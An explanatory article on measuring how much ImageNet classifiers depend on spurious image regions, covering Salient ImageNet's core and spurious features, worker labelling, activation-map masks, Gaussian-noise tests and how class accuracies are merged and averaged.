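# Measuring an image classifier's dependence on spurious regions with core and spurious accuracy

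## What the measurement asks and the terms it uses

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list, such as "drake", the male duck. Photographs of drakes tend to show a bird on water, so a classifier can label many of them correctly by recognising the water and making little use of the bird. Its accuracy, the share of pictures it classifies correctly, may still be high. In *Causal ImageNet*, Singla and Feizi (2021) proposed testing for this by adding random noise to the water and, separately, to the bird, then comparing how far accuracy falls in each case. They found that a widely used network relied mostly on the surroundings for some classes, including drake.

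Classifiers of this kind are neural networks. The network receives a picture as a grid of pixels, each represented by a few numbers for colour and brightness. Training adjusts the network's internal weights until its outputs match the labels that people have given to a large set of example pictures. Here the examples come from ImageNet, which Deng and colleagues introduced in 2009. The version that researchers use for classification has 1,000 classes, each with about 1,300 training pictures and another 50 held back for testing. Each picture is labelled only with its class, not with which pixels show the duck and which show the pond, so training does not penalize a network for relying on the pond.

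A classifier that relies on an object's surroundings can fail when they change. Singla and Feizi describe a network that Arjovsky and colleagues trained to tell cows from camels. Most of the cows in the training pictures stood on green pasture and most of the camels in desert, and the network failed on cows standing on sandy beaches. *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (Singla, Moayeri and Feizi, 2022) gives medical examples, including a COVID-19 detector that relied on text markers printed on chest radiographs and a pneumonia detector that learned to recognise which hospital system a scan came from, in part by a metal token visible in the image. Newer networks have the same problem. *UNBOX* (2026), which describes a method for probing classifiers from their outputs alone, reports one that identifies daisies more by the vegetation behind them than by the form of the flower.

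Ordinary testing does not reveal a classifier's dependence on spurious regions if the test and training pictures come from the same source, because both sets contain the same coincidences.

### Core and spurious features

A core feature of a class is a visual feature that is part of the object the class names, such as the head of a bird for a class of birds. A spurious feature tends to appear with the object but is not part of it, such as fingers for the class "band aid". In the first version of their paper, Singla and Feizi wrote "causal" instead of "core", though they conceded that they used causality in a very loose sense. They changed the word to "core" in *Salient ImageNet*, the version published at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2022, and later work has mostly followed them.

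Workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, look at examples of a feature and judge whether it belongs to the object. The instructions that Singla and Feizi gave them make the distinction clearer than the definition does. A cougar's nose, a cat's whiskers and the structure of a steel bridge count as parts of the object. Greenery behind a grasshopper and water behind an albatross count as background. Other examples are separate objects, such as the baby in a bassinet, the branch under a bird, or the flowers that a groom wears. Graffiti on a freight car is also in this group, although it is painted on the car itself.

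A spurious region can therefore be in the foreground. In a picture of a baby in a bassinet, the baby is in the foreground but is not part of the bassinet, so a method that only compared foreground with background would credit a classifier for recognising the baby.

Whether a feature is spurious or core always depends on the class it is paired with. Under the instructions, legs are part of a lobster but not part of a maillot, a dancer's garment, although most pictures of either show legs. Singla and colleagues show one feature, probably mountains, that is spurious for the classes Alpine ibex, marmot and ski but core for valley and volcano. This also suggests how a network comes to rely on a spurious feature. It must detect mountains well to recognize volcanoes, and it can then use the same detector as evidence for ibexes.

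Before settling on the definition by parts, Singla and Feizi told workers in early studies that a spurious feature was one that could be removed without changing the object's label. Workers followed this rule correctly when they called a dog's limbs spurious, since a dog without visible limbs is still recognisably a dog. But most objects are recognisable from several of their parts, so almost any single part can be removed, and applying the rule strictly would leave few or no core features. Singla and Feizi instead asked whether the feature is part of the definition of the object, which makes the limbs core.

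The repair defines a spurious feature as one that isn't part of the object, rather than one that can be removed without changing the label. The drawback is that this definition ignores how well the feature predicts the class. Water counts as spurious even if it appears with albatrosses in every photograph anyone is likely to take.

Elsewhere in the literature, "spurious" often means something else. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024), a survey of how papers in the field use the term, found very few that relied on a formal causal definition. The most common informal sense, in 44% of the papers, is that a correlation is spurious if it fails to carry over to unseen data. In 36% it is spurious if it is irrelevant to the task, and in 18% if a human would not use it. The definition by parts is closest to the relevance sense, and partly reflects the human one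 because workers apply it by eye. It is not a claim about unseen data. Another survey, *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024), formally defines a spurious attribute as one that does not predict the label, which would make it much harder to say whether the albatross's water is spurious. Work on newer networks still uses roughly Singla and Feizi's distinction between core and non-core features. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) adopts it and describes the non-core features as peripheral or incidental to the task.

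### The formal version

In an appendix Singla and Feizi also state the distinction in terms of probability. Let L be the label, C the core features and S the spurious features of a picture, all treated as random variables. The claim is that L and S are independent once C is given:

P(L, S | C) = P(L | C) · P(S | C)

Water and the label "drake" are correlated across all pictures. But among pictures in which the bird looks the same, knowing whether there is water doesn't help predict the label. Singla and Feizi connect this to Reichenbach's common cause principle, according to which two correlated things that don't cause each other have a common cause, and become independent once that cause is held fixed. Here the core features serve as the common cause.

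The model comes from *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* (Khani and Liang, 2020), where it has an especially simple form. The core features z determine both the target, y = f(z), and the spurious feature, s = g(z), so s has no information about y that z lacks. Khani and Liang prove that ignoring s can still make a model less accurate, and their smallest example shows why. Suppose y = 2z₁ + 2z₂ and s = z₁ + αz₂, and the only training example has z₁ = 1 and z₂ = 0, hence s = 1 and y = 2. Of all the solutions that fit this example, training picks the one with the smallest sum of squared weights. A model given only the core features learns to predict 2z₁, with no weight on z₂ because z₂ was zero in training. A model trained on s as well learns to predict z₁ + s, which equals 2z₁ + αz₂. When α is between 0 and 4, this model is more accurate on new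 data, because its weight on z₂ is closer to the true value of 2.

So a spurious feature can be redundant in principle and still help a network that learned from limited data or is given a picture that shows little of the object. Singla and colleagues give the example of a matchstick that lies mostly outside the frame. The flame is spurious for the class, but it is good evidence that a matchstick is there, and it led the network they examined to the right answer. This is consistent with the independence condition, which assumes that all of C is given, whereas a photograph may show only a little of it. For the same network, Singla and colleagues also looked at the classes where one kind of feature, core or spurious, was stronger in pictures wrongly assigned to the class and the other kind was stronger in pictures rightly assigned to it. Spurious features contributed to the error in 84 of these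 classes and helped the network reach the right answer in only 17.

Singla and Feizi call the formal definition incomplete because in practice there may be confounding factors that the model leaves out. They may have in mind cases like the pneumonia detector. If one hospital treats more pneumonia than another, the hospital links the metal token to the diagnosis through a path that doesn't involve the lungs. The token can then help predict the diagnosis even when the lungs in the scan leave it uncertain.

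A second gap, which they do not mention, is that the condition takes the division into C and S as given and offers little help in making it. If C contains a dog's head and body, the limbs may well satisfy the condition for S, because the head and body already determine the label. This repeats the removal rule and leads to the same result that the workers found. The formal version is best read as an explanation of the distinction, since the labels used in the measurement come from the question about parts.

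### Noise as a test of use

Testing whether a classifier uses a region requires disturbing that region and leaving the rest of the image alone. A mask marks the region. It is a grid the same size as the image, with a number for every pixel. The masks in this method are soft, meaning their values change gradually between 0, where the feature is absent, and 1, where it is strongest.

The disturbance is Gaussian noise, which adds a random number to each pixel value, making some pixels brighter and others darker. The numbers come from a bell-shaped normal distribution centered on zero, and its standard deviation sets the typical size of the change. Where the mask is 1, the standard deviation is σ, called the noise level. Where the mask is 0.5, it is half of σ, and where the mask is 0, the picture doesn't change. The result looks like a photograph with a patch of grain over the water or the bird.

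Singla and Feizi considered painting the region black, which would be simpler. They decided against it because the networks they wanted to test had not trained on pictures with black patches, so a drop in accuracy might be due to the unfamiliar patch rather than the loss of what it covered. Moderate noise leaves the region's content visible, which also limits the effect of an inaccurate mask, and cameras naturally produce this kind of noise. Using noise reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it, because noise confined to one part of a picture is also unusual.

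Singla and colleagues state that the whole method depends on the assumption that noise in a region should not affect a model's answers if the model does not use the region's content. If noise there lowers accuracy, then the model does use that content. This assumption can fail, since a network may react to the noise itself, but it is a reasonable starting point.

Accuracy that holds steady when noise is added to a region does not prove that the model ignores the region, so it is less informative than a fall in accuracy. Some networks tolerate noise very well, and Singla and colleagues point out that such a network will keep its accuracy wherever the noise is added, whatever features it relies on. Redundant features can have the same effect. A classifier that can recognise a drake from either the head or the water may lose no accuracy when noise covers only one of them, much as a person can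 still recognise a dog without seeing its limbs.

### Which accuracy is which

Core accuracy and spurious accuracy are named after the part of the image that stays intact, not the part that receives the noise. Readers often get this backwards.

| Measure | Where the noise goes | What stays intact | What a good model should show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | Nowhere | The whole picture | High |
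| Core accuracy | Spurious regions | Core regions | High |
| Spurious accuracy | Core regions | Everything else | Low |

Core accuracy is accuracy with noise on the spurious regions. In the revised 2022 version, the noise covers everything outside the core regions, including areas not labelled spurious, but the measure is still named for the region left without noise. Informally, core accuracy is how well the classifier does using the object, and spurious accuracy is how well it does using the surroundings. This description is loose because noise degrades a region without erasing it.

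Part of the confusion comes from the first paper, where Singla and Feizi also use "spurious drop" to mean the accuracy lost when noise is added to spurious regions. That loss is clean accuracy minus core accuracy, so a large spurious drop goes with a low core accuracy. It is safer to state which regions received the noise.

Noise on the water should hardly affect a classifier that recognises drakes by the bird, so its core accuracy should stay close to its clean accuracy. Noise on the bird should greatly reduce its accuracy, so its spurious accuracy should be low. A classifier that still answers "drake" when the bird is badly degraded is either very tolerant of noise or relying on the pond. Low spurious accuracy counts in a model's favour only alongside high core accuracy, because a network that breaks down under any noise will score low on both.

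## How core and spurious regions are found and labelled

The noise test needs masks of the core and spurious regions in many pictures, and ImageNet's class labels don't supply them. Most earlier projects asked people to think of features that might mislead a classifier, then mark those features in each picture. This is expensive for 1,000 classes, and it misses any feature that nobody thought of. Singla and Feizi instead started by looking for visual patterns that a trained network responds to, then asked workers whether each pattern belongs to the object. The workers judged each pattern from five pictures, and Singla and Feizi used the network's responses to extend that judgement to many more.

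### Neural features of a robust model

The patterns come from a ResNet-50, a widely used image classification network. Just before it computes its class scores, the network reduces a picture to 2,048 numbers. Each number is the activation of one unit, which Singla and Feizi call a neural feature. For instance, one unit might respond strongly to water and weakly to most other things.

Units in an ordinary network are often hard to interpret. Altering an image to maximize one unit's activation tends to produce noisy changes that people can't see. Engstrom and colleagues found in 2019 that the same procedure produces visible changes in robust models, whose units often correspond to things a person can name.

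A robust model is trained with adversarial training. At each step, the training program searches for the small change to a picture that most increases the network's error, then trains the network on the altered picture. Here the change was limited to an l2 radius of 3, so the squared changes to all the pixel values could add up to at most 9. If the largest allowed change were spread evenly over a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, each value would change by less than 1% of the brightness range. A network trained to withstand such changes gains little from relying on faint patterns, which probably explains why its units are easier to interpret.

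Robust models are less accurate than ordinary ones. On the test pictures of the extended dataset, Singla and colleagues measured 82% accuracy for a robust ResNet-50 of this kind and 92% for an ordinary one. The loss matters little here, because the robust model is used only to find features and draw masks for testing other networks. *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022) concludes, from photographs that show a spurious feature without the object, that the features a robust model reveals also mislead other ImageNet classifiers. That supports using these features to test other networks, though those networks may also rely on features that the robust model does not reveal.

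Inspecting all 2,048 units for every class would take too long, so Singla and Feizi rank them. A ResNet-50 computes the score for a class by multiplying each unit's activation by a weight and adding up the products, plus a constant. The importance of unit j for class i is its average contribution to this sum:

IV(i, j) = r̄ⱼ(i) · w(i, j)

Here r̄ⱼ(i) is the mean activation of unit j over the training pictures that the robust model assigns to class i, and w(i, j) is the unit's weight for that class. A unit with a mean activation of 2 and a weight of 0.5 adds 1 to the average score, while a more active unit with a mean activation of 4 and a weight of 0.1 adds only 0.4. The five units with the highest importance are selected for each class.

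An earlier method, Barlow, selected units by how informative they were about a network's errors. It could miss a network's reliance on the surroundings if that reliance led to correct labels for every picture of a class, since there would be no errors to explain. The importance score does not use errors, but it considers only one class at a time. A unit that raises the scores of rival classes by the same amount can therefore rank high even though it has little effect on which class the network chooses.

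Five units is also a small share of 2,048. In the first dataset, at least 19 spurious features appeared at each rank from one to five, and they were more common at ranks four and five. Singla and Feizi suggest that a thorough analysis may need to include units ranked below fifth.

### How workers label a feature

Five Mechanical Turk workers judged each pairing of a class with one of its units. One side of the screen showed the five pictures that activate the unit most, out of those the robust model assigns to the class. A heatmap over each picture marked the most active region in red. This side also showed an amplified copy of each picture, altered in 25 steps to raise the unit's activation, which exaggerates whatever the unit responds to. The other side gave the class's name, a definition, links to Wikipedia and three example pictures.

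The five workers each chose whether the red region was on the main object, a separate object or the background. If at least three chose the main object, the feature counts as core for that class. Otherwise it counts as spurious, even if the workers disagreed about whether the region was on a separate object or the background.

The amplified copies are meant for cases where the heatmap covers more than one thing. For one unit, the red region covered both a cougar and some wires, and the amplified copy made clear that the unit responded to the wires. But the workers seem to have made little use of these copies. In the reasons they had to give for their answers, the word "highlighted", the label for the heatmaps, appears more than 1,200 times and "amplified" only 29 times. The heatmap was probably often enough, as with one feature of the class "barn spider", where all five workers could see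 that the red region was on the spider. Where the heatmap was ambiguous, though, some labels may be guesses.

Singla and Feizi admitted only workers who had completed at least 1,000 tasks with an approval rate of 95% or more, and they rejected short or generic reasons. They note that the procedure may not work for features without a location in the picture, such as a person's gender or race, because a heatmap cannot isolate them.

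### From a label to a set of masks

Once a feature has a label, making the masks takes no further human work. A program selects the 65 pictures that activate the unit most from the class's training pictures, which number about 1,300. These pictures belong to the class according to ImageNet's label, whereas the workers saw pictures chosen by the robust model's prediction, so the 65 can include pictures that the robust model got wrong.

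The mask comes from the previous layer, where the unit has a coarse grid of values, one for each part of the image. The network averages these values to obtain the activation. Singla and Feizi rescale them to run from 0 to 1 and enlarge the grid to the size of the image. The result is the neural activation map, which serves as a core mask or a spurious mask depending on the feature's label.

In a ResNet-50, the activation map for a 224 by 224 pixel image has only 7 by 7 cells, so each cell covers 32 by 32 pixels. The enlarged map is too blurry to follow the edge of a wing or a spider's leg. Rescaling also gives every map a maximum of 1, so an image that barely contains the feature would get a mask with the same peak value as an image full of it. Keeping only the images with the highest activations guards against this.

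A picture can be in the top 65 for several units of its class, so it can have several masks, which are merged before the test. The 1,160 pairs in the first dataset give 75,400 masks on 52,521 different pictures.

### The two datasets

To limit the cost, Singla and Feizi began with 232 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. They took the 50 classes with the highest accuracy and the 50 with the lowest, for both an ordinary and a robust ResNet-50. They did this once with the pictures grouped by true label and once by the network's prediction, then combined the lists. Workers found at least one spurious feature in 93 of the 232 classes, or 40%, but this share can't be generalised to all of ImageNet because the selection favoured classes with very high or very low accuracy. Singla and colleagues later labelled features for the other 768 classes in the same way, and the share for all 1,000 is 36%. They named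 the extended dataset Salient ImageNet-1M.

| | First dataset | Extended dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Classes | 232 | 1,000 |
| Class-feature pairs | 1,160 | 5,000 |
| Core pairs | 1,000 | 4,370 |
| Spurious pairs | 160 | 630 |
| Classes with at least one spurious feature | 93 | 357 |
| Classes with only spurious features | 3 | 15 |
| Pictures | 52,521 | 226,946 for testing, 1,054,221 for training |

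In the first dataset, three classes have only spurious features: space bar, miniskirt and seat belt. The extended dataset has 15 such classes, which also include ski, snorkel and volleyball. The pipeline produces no core masks for these classes, although the robust model may use the object through units outside its top five.

The extended dataset uses the top 65 pictures for each pair for testing and the rest for training. All of them come from ImageNet's training set. The split separates training pictures from test pictures for networks trained on the extended dataset, but an ordinary ImageNet network has already trained on the test pictures and their labels. Its clean accuracy on them is therefore likely to be higher than on new photographs.

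### Whether the masks stay on one feature

Each label is based on five pictures, so the masks on other pictures are useful only if they highlight the same feature. To check this for each of the 160 spurious features in the first dataset, workers compared two groups from the 65 pictures: the five with the highest activations and the five with the lowest. If the focus is the same in both groups, it is probably the same in the pictures between them. For 152 features, or 95%, most workers answered that the focus was the same. Singla and Feizi did not run this check on the core features.

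Singla and colleagues checked all 5,000 class-unit pairs, covering the 260 pictures of each class that most activate the unit. For each pair, workers saw 15 heatmaps in three groups of five. They judged whether any heatmap stood out from the others in its group, and whether all three groups focused on the same thing. Of the core pairs, 96.48% passed (4,216 of 4,370), against 86.83% of the spurious pairs (547 of 630). The pass mark is uncertain because it is a majority of the five workers in the main text but at least four in an appendix.

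A spurious mask is therefore more likely than a core mask to cover something other than what it is meant to mark. This may be because most pictures of a class show parts of the object, while the surroundings vary, so a class may not have 260 pictures with the same flowers or wires. The problem should be smaller in the test set, which uses only the top 65 pictures for each pair.

The "1M" in the dataset's name refers to its 1,096,160 validated core masks, 260 for each of the 4,216 core pairs that passed. The project page, University of Maryland's *Salient Imagenet Dataset*, lists 6,405,835 masks, exactly five for every picture in ImageNet's training set. About four-fifths of those lie beyond the top 260, the range the study covered, and Singla and colleagues warn that they may be of lower quality.

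Both studies tested whether the masks consistently mark one feature, but not whether their outlines are accurate. Masks that covered only half of a bird's head in every picture would pass, as would masks that always extended onto the water. Singla and colleagues found that core masks often miss part of the core region, and they show a spurious mask that mainly marks the background but also covers much of the core region. Neither study rechecked the core and spurious labels, so a feature that workers had mislabelled could still pass.

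### Masks from people and from other models

Testing an outline requires a more accurate one. *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity* (Moayeri, Pope and colleagues, 2022) collected such outlines for about 26,000 ImageNet pictures. Workers drew masks of the objects and of 18 kinds of attribute, including wings, wheels and floppy ears. Agreement between two masks is usually measured by intersection over union (IoU), the area that both cover divided by the area that at least one covers. For each attribute, the researchers chose the unit whose activation maps overlapped best with the drawn masks on a few pictures, then checked the overlap on other pictures of the same class. The overlap stayed high for some combinations of attribute and class, such as floppy ears on dogs. This suggests that activation maps can locate a part well, though they may not always do so.

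Hand-drawn masks have sharper edges, but they take more work and are not perfect either. Moayeri, Singla and Feizi collected them in *Hard ImageNet* (2022) for the 15 classes that had no core features, covering 19,097 training pictures and 750 validation pictures. Workers needed an IoU of at least 0.65 to pass an entrance test, and they averaged 0.76 on check pictures mixed in with the later work. For each validation picture, five workers each drew a mask, and a majority vote decided each pixel. A mask of the whole object separates a drake from everything around it but doesn't show which part of the surroundings a classifier uses, whereas a spurious activation map can pick out the water.

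*Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, published in a journal in April 2026, replaces activation maps with the boxes that people have drawn around objects in ImageNet's validation pictures. It leaves out 11,221 pictures whose box fills almost the whole frame. The boxes are inconsistent. In the class "rapeseed", for example, one covers a few plants and another covers the entire field. The method compares how much the network depends on patches outside and inside the box, and a score of 1 means equal influence. For 12,419 pictures that also had finer masks, using masks instead of boxes usually changed the score by less than 0.05, though the change was larger for diagonal or sparsely shaped objects. A rough outline may therefore be enough for many pictures, at least in a test that removes patches instead of adding noise.

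Segment Anything, a model that outlines an object when a user supplies a point or a box, can produce detailed masks with much less work. *Corner Cases* (2025) uses Segment Anything's masks to erase objects from ImageNet pictures, after widening each mask to avoid leaving traces at the edge. It also compares ImageNet's boxes with those from Grounding DINO, a model that locates objects from a text description. The average IoU was 0.87, but 139 classes fell below 0.8.

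A model that outlines objects on request could mark spurious features too, but someone would first have to decide which ones to look for. *SpurLens* (2025), which tests language models that accept images, uses GPT-4 to propose 32 features that might be spurious for each of 100 ImageNet classes. For the great white shark, the feature with the largest effect was a boat, the ocean or fish, depending on the model tested. This is again a list of guesses, which Singla and Feizi wanted to avoid, although a language model can easily produce a long one. The units of a robust model can still reveal a feature that is not on the list.

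## Merging the masks and computing the two accuracies for a class

To compute an accuracy from the labelled masks, a program must choose which pictures to test, merge each picture's masks into one, add the noise and count the correct answers. The rules below are from the original 2021 procedure. Singla and colleagues changed the picture sets and the masks in their 2022 revision.

### Which pictures count

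Let T be the set of 232 classes. For a class i, C(i) is the set of core features among its five features, and S(i) is the set of spurious ones. Singla and Feizi write D(i, j) for the 65 training pictures of class i that most activate feature j, together with the activation map of feature j for each picture. They then form two larger sets:

DS(i) = the union of D(i, j) over all j in S(i)

DC(i) = the union of D(i, j) over all j in C(i)

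A union lists each picture once, even if several of the smaller sets contain it. Core accuracy uses DS(i), because noise is added to the spurious regions and only pictures in this set have a spurious mask. Spurious accuracy uses DC(i).

A picture that ranks in the top 65 for several features has a mask for each. The five sets of a class have 325 entries in total but contain only about 226 different pictures on average, so a picture has about 1.4 masks. If a class has one spurious feature, DS(i) contains exactly 65 pictures, and each accounts for about 1.5 percentage points of core accuracy. If all five features are core, DC(i) can contain from 65 to 325 pictures.

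A feature's mask applies only to pictures in that feature's set. Suppose a picture ranks 10th in its class for water and 66th for reeds, and both features are spurious. The noise will cover the water but not the reeds, even if the reeds are plainly visible. The cutoff avoids most false masks on pictures without reeds, but it misses some real reeds.

Regions that the masks miss can raise both accuracies. A classifier that relies on reeds can still use any that received no noise, which makes its core accuracy too high. Similarly, an unmasked wing can keep spurious accuracy up when the noise covers only the head. Singla and Feizi acknowledge the related problem that their definition of core accuracy is incomplete, because the dataset may contain spurious features they did not find.

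Anyone using the released masks has to apply the cutoff deliberately. The extended dataset stores all five masks for every picture, and according to the project's website, Salient Imagenet, the loading code merges them into a single core mask. A program that merged all the stored masks would not reproduce the original procedure, which first checks whether the picture belongs to D(i, j).

### The procedure for one class

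The following steps compute both accuracies for class i and a classifier h.

1. Run the robust model on every training picture with label i. For each of the class's five features j, keep the 65 pictures with the highest activation, along with their activation maps, as D(i, j).
2. Combine the sets D(i, j) of the spurious features into DS(i), keeping one copy of each picture.
3. For each picture x in DS(i), find the spurious features whose sets contain x. At every pixel, take the largest value among their maps. The result is the merged spurious mask, s.
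4. For every colour value in x, draw a random number from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Multiply it by the value of s at that pixel and by the noise level σ, then add the product to x.
5. Run h on the noisy picture and record whether it chooses class i.
6. Divide the number of correct answers by the number of pictures in DS(i). This is the core accuracy for the class.
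7. Repeat steps 2 to 6 with the core features, using DC(i) and the merged core mask c. This gives the spurious accuracy.
8. Run h on the pictures of DS(i) and of DC(i) without noise to obtain the clean accuracy on each set.

In symbols, the merging rule in step 3 sets the mask at the pixel in row p and column q to

s(p, q) = max of m_j(p, q) over all j in S(i) for which x is in D(i, j)

where m_j is the activation map of feature j for picture x. The noisy picture is

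x + σ(z ⊙ s)

where z is the grid of random numbers and ⊙ means multiplying value by value. The two accuracies for the class are

acc_C(i) = (1 / |DS(i)|) · Σ 1[h(x + σ(z ⊙ s)) = i], summed over x in DS(i)

acc_S(i) = (1 / |DC(i)|) · Σ 1[h(x + σ(z ⊙ c)) = i], summed over x in DC(i)

The bars denote the number of pictures in a set, and 1[…] equals 1 if the classifier predicts class i and 0 otherwise. Each picture gets one random draw of z, so a second run with new random numbers can change the accuracy slightly.

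Because the masks don't depend on h, a program can build them once and reuse them for any number of classifiers. It can also test one feature at a time, without merging masks, by using D(i, j) and the map of feature j alone.

### Why take the maximum

Singla and Feizi wanted a single mask that covers all the labelled spurious features in an image. For masks of zeros and ones, taking the maximum of the individual masks at each pixel achieves this, because the result is 1 wherever at least one mask is 1. For soft masks, the most active feature at each pixel determines how much noise that pixel gets.

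In this example, a picture has a water mask and a reed mask. Over a strip of four pixels, the water mask has the values 0.9, 0.4, 0 and 0, and the reed mask has 0.2, 0.7, 0.1 and 0. Neither reaches 1 in the strip because both peak elsewhere in the picture. The table compares taking the maximum of the masks with taking their mean or their sum capped at 1. The noise column gives the standard deviation of the noise at each pixel for σ = 0.25, the level Singla and Feizi used to test single features because it leaves the content recognisable.

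| Rule | Merged mask | Noise at σ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 0.9, 0.7, 0.1, 0 | 0.225, 0.175, 0.025, 0 |
| Mean | 0.55, 0.55, 0.05, 0 | 0.1375, 0.1375, 0.0125, 0 |
| Clipped sum | 1, 1, 0.1, 0 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.025, 0 |

Averaging the masks weakens the noise on any feature that the other masks don't cover. A pixel with a value of 1 in the water mask and 0 in the reed mask would get only half the intended noise, and with four masks it could get a quarter. Pictures with many masks would get weaker noise on each feature than pictures with one, so core accuracy would depend partly on the number of masks.

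The clipped sum, by contrast, gives pixels too much noise where features overlap. Two maps with a value of 0.5 at the same pixel would add up to 1, so a pixel on the blurred margin of both features would get as much noise as the centre of either. Such margins are common because the maps are coarse. If two units of the robust model respond to the same water and produce the same map, the sum also doubles every value, up to the limit of 1, whereas the maximum leaves the map unchanged.

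The choice of rule considerably affects the amount of noise. One way to measure this is to sum the squared mask values, since the expected squared size of the noise is proportional to that sum. In the four-pixel strip, the sum is 1.31 for the maximum, 0.61 for the mean and 2.01 for the clipped sum.

Under the maximum rule, adding a mask can increase the noise at a pixel but never reduce it. Classes have more core features than spurious ones, which affects the comparison between the two accuracies. The 229 classes with at least one core feature average 4.4 of them, while the 93 classes with at least one spurious feature average 1.7. Merged core masks will therefore tend to cover more of the picture, though the cutoff and the overlap between maps reduce the difference. More noise on the core regions lowers spurious accuracy, which makes a classifier look more dependent on the object than it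 is. Singla and Feizi noticed that the amount of noise varies between features, so they repeated their single-feature tests with similar average amounts of noise on core and spurious features and found similar trends. This is reassuring about the single-feature results but doesn't remove the imbalance between merged masks.

The merged core and spurious masks can also overlap. Merging takes the maximum separately for each kind of mask, so a pixel at the edge of a drake's breast can have a value of 0.6 in the core mask and 0.7 in the spurious mask. That pixel then gets noise in both tests.

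### The pixel scale and clipping

The noise formula leaves two choices to the programmer, one of which is the scale of the pixel values. Image files usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and programs often divide by 255 to get values from 0 to 1. Many classifiers then normalise these values by subtracting each colour's average and dividing by its standard deviation, which is roughly 0.225 for ImageNet.

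The strength of noise with a σ of 0.25 depends on the scale of the pixel values. On the scale from 0 to 1, it equals about 64 of the 255 brightness steps, which produces clearly visible grain. On normalised values, it equals about 14 steps. On the scale from 0 to 255, it would be a quarter of one step, far too little to explain the large drops in accuracy that Singla and Feizi report. The scale from 0 to 1 is the most natural reading, because the formula adds the noise to the picture itself and normalisation is usually part of preparing the picture for a particular network. But the formula would work equally well on normalised values.

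The other choice is whether to clip the noisy image, setting values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1. A network can process values outside this range, so clipping isn't necessary unless the program saves the image as an ordinary image file. Clipping changes the test in very bright and very dark regions. For a pure white pixel with a mask value of 1 and σ = 0.25, half of the random draws would push the value above 1, and clipping would return it to 1. The remaining noise has a standard deviation of about 0.146 instead of 0.25, and it darkens the pixel by 0.1 on average. A spurious region of snow would therefore turn slightly grey and receive less noise than a region of mid-brown soil with the same mask.

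Anyone reproducing the published numbers should take both settings from Singla and Feizi's released code. For a new comparison between classifiers, it matters more that every classifier receives the same noisy images, with any normalisation applied after the noise is added.

### A small class worked through

Suppose an invented class "drake" has only eight pictures and four features. Water and reeds are spurious, and the head and the wing are core. To keep the sets small, each feature keeps its top three pictures instead of 65:

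- D(drake, water) contains pictures 1, 2 and 3.
- D(drake, reeds) contains pictures 3, 4 and 5.
- D(drake, head) contains pictures 1, 4 and 6.
- D(drake, wing) contains pictures 4, 6 and 7.

DS(drake) then consists of pictures 1 to 5, and DC(drake) of pictures 1, 4, 6 and 7. Picture 8 isn't in the top three for any feature, so neither test uses it. The table gives made-up answers for one classifier, with a dash where the procedure doesn't run the test.

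| Picture | Spurious masks | Core masks | No noise | Noise on spurious regions | Noise on core regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Water | Head | Right | Right | Right |
| 2 | Water | None | Right | Wrong | – |
| 3 | Water, reeds | None | Right | Wrong | – |
| 4 | Reeds | Head, wing | Right | Right | Right |
| 5 | Reeds | None | Wrong | Wrong | – |
| 6 | None | Head, wing | Right | – | Wrong |
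| 7 | None | Wing | Right | – | Right |

Picture 3 has two spurious masks, which the program merges as in the four-pixel strip. Pictures 4 and 6 each have two core masks, which it merges the same way. Every other mask goes into the noise formula unchanged.

The classifier is right on two of the five pictures in DS(drake) when noise is added to the spurious regions, so its core accuracy is 40%. It is right on three of the four pictures in DC(drake) when noise is added to the core regions, so its spurious accuracy is 75%. The core-spurious gap is 40 minus 75, or −35 percentage points, which suggests heavy reliance on the surroundings.

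Part of that gap has nothing to do with noise. Clean accuracy is 80% on DS(drake), because picture 5 is wrong from the start, and 100% on DC(drake). The accuracy drop is therefore 40 points for noise on the spurious regions and 25 points for noise on the core regions. In general, the gap splits into two parts:

core-spurious gap = (clean accuracy on DS − clean accuracy on DC) + (drop from core noise − drop from spurious noise)

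For the invented class, this is (80 − 100) + (25 − 40) = −20 − 15 = −35, so more than half of the gap comes from the difference between the picture sets. Singla and Feizi point out that clean accuracy can differ between DS(i) and DC(i), and in their main comparison of models they plot drops in accuracy instead of the two accuracies.

Using drops removes the difference in clean accuracy, but the drops still come from different sets of pictures. Only pictures 1 and 4 receive both tests, and the classifier gets both pictures right in each test, so it shows no preference for the surroundings on these two. Two pictures are far too few to judge by. A real class offers more, but the number in both sets depends on how often the class's core and spurious features peak in the same pictures.

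### Averaging over classes

The accuracy of a model is the average of its class accuracies:

acc_C = (1 / |T|) · Σ acc_C(i), summed over all i in T

and likewise for acc_S. Every class has the same weight, however many pictures its set contains. Suppose a second invented class has three pictures in its DS set and the classifier gets all of them right under noise. The average core accuracy of the two classes is then (40 + 100) / 2, or 70%. Pooling the pictures would instead give five right out of eight, or 62.5%. Equal weights stop classes with several spurious features, which tend to have larger sets, from dominating the result.

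As written, though, the formula for core accuracy can't be computed. It averages over all 232 classes, but 139 of them have no spurious feature, so their DS(i) is empty and their class accuracy is zero divided by zero. Spurious accuracy has the same problem for the three classes with only spurious features, because their DC(i) is empty.

There are several ways to handle classes with a missing accuracy, and they give very different averages. Suppose a classifier has a core accuracy of 80% on the 93 classes where it exists, and a spurious accuracy of 80% on the 229 classes where that exists. Leaving out the empty classes gives 80% for both. Counting each empty class as 0 while still dividing by 232 reduces core accuracy to 32% and spurious accuracy to 79%, a gap of −47 points caused entirely by the empty classes. Even a perfect classifier could not exceed a core accuracy of 40% under that rule.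 Counting each empty class as 100%, on the grounds that there is no spurious region to disturb, raises core accuracy to 92% and spurious accuracy to just over 80%.

The sensible fix is to leave out the empty classes, as Singla and Feizi probably did. Singla and colleagues later wrote that the original measurement used only pictures with the required mask, and they criticised it for computing the two accuracies on different classes. That criticism fits an average over only the classes that have such pictures, in which case the divisor should be 93 for core accuracy and 229 for spurious accuracy. Their revised formula still has a small version of the flaw because it divides by all 1,000 classes, although 15 have no core feature and so no pictures to test.

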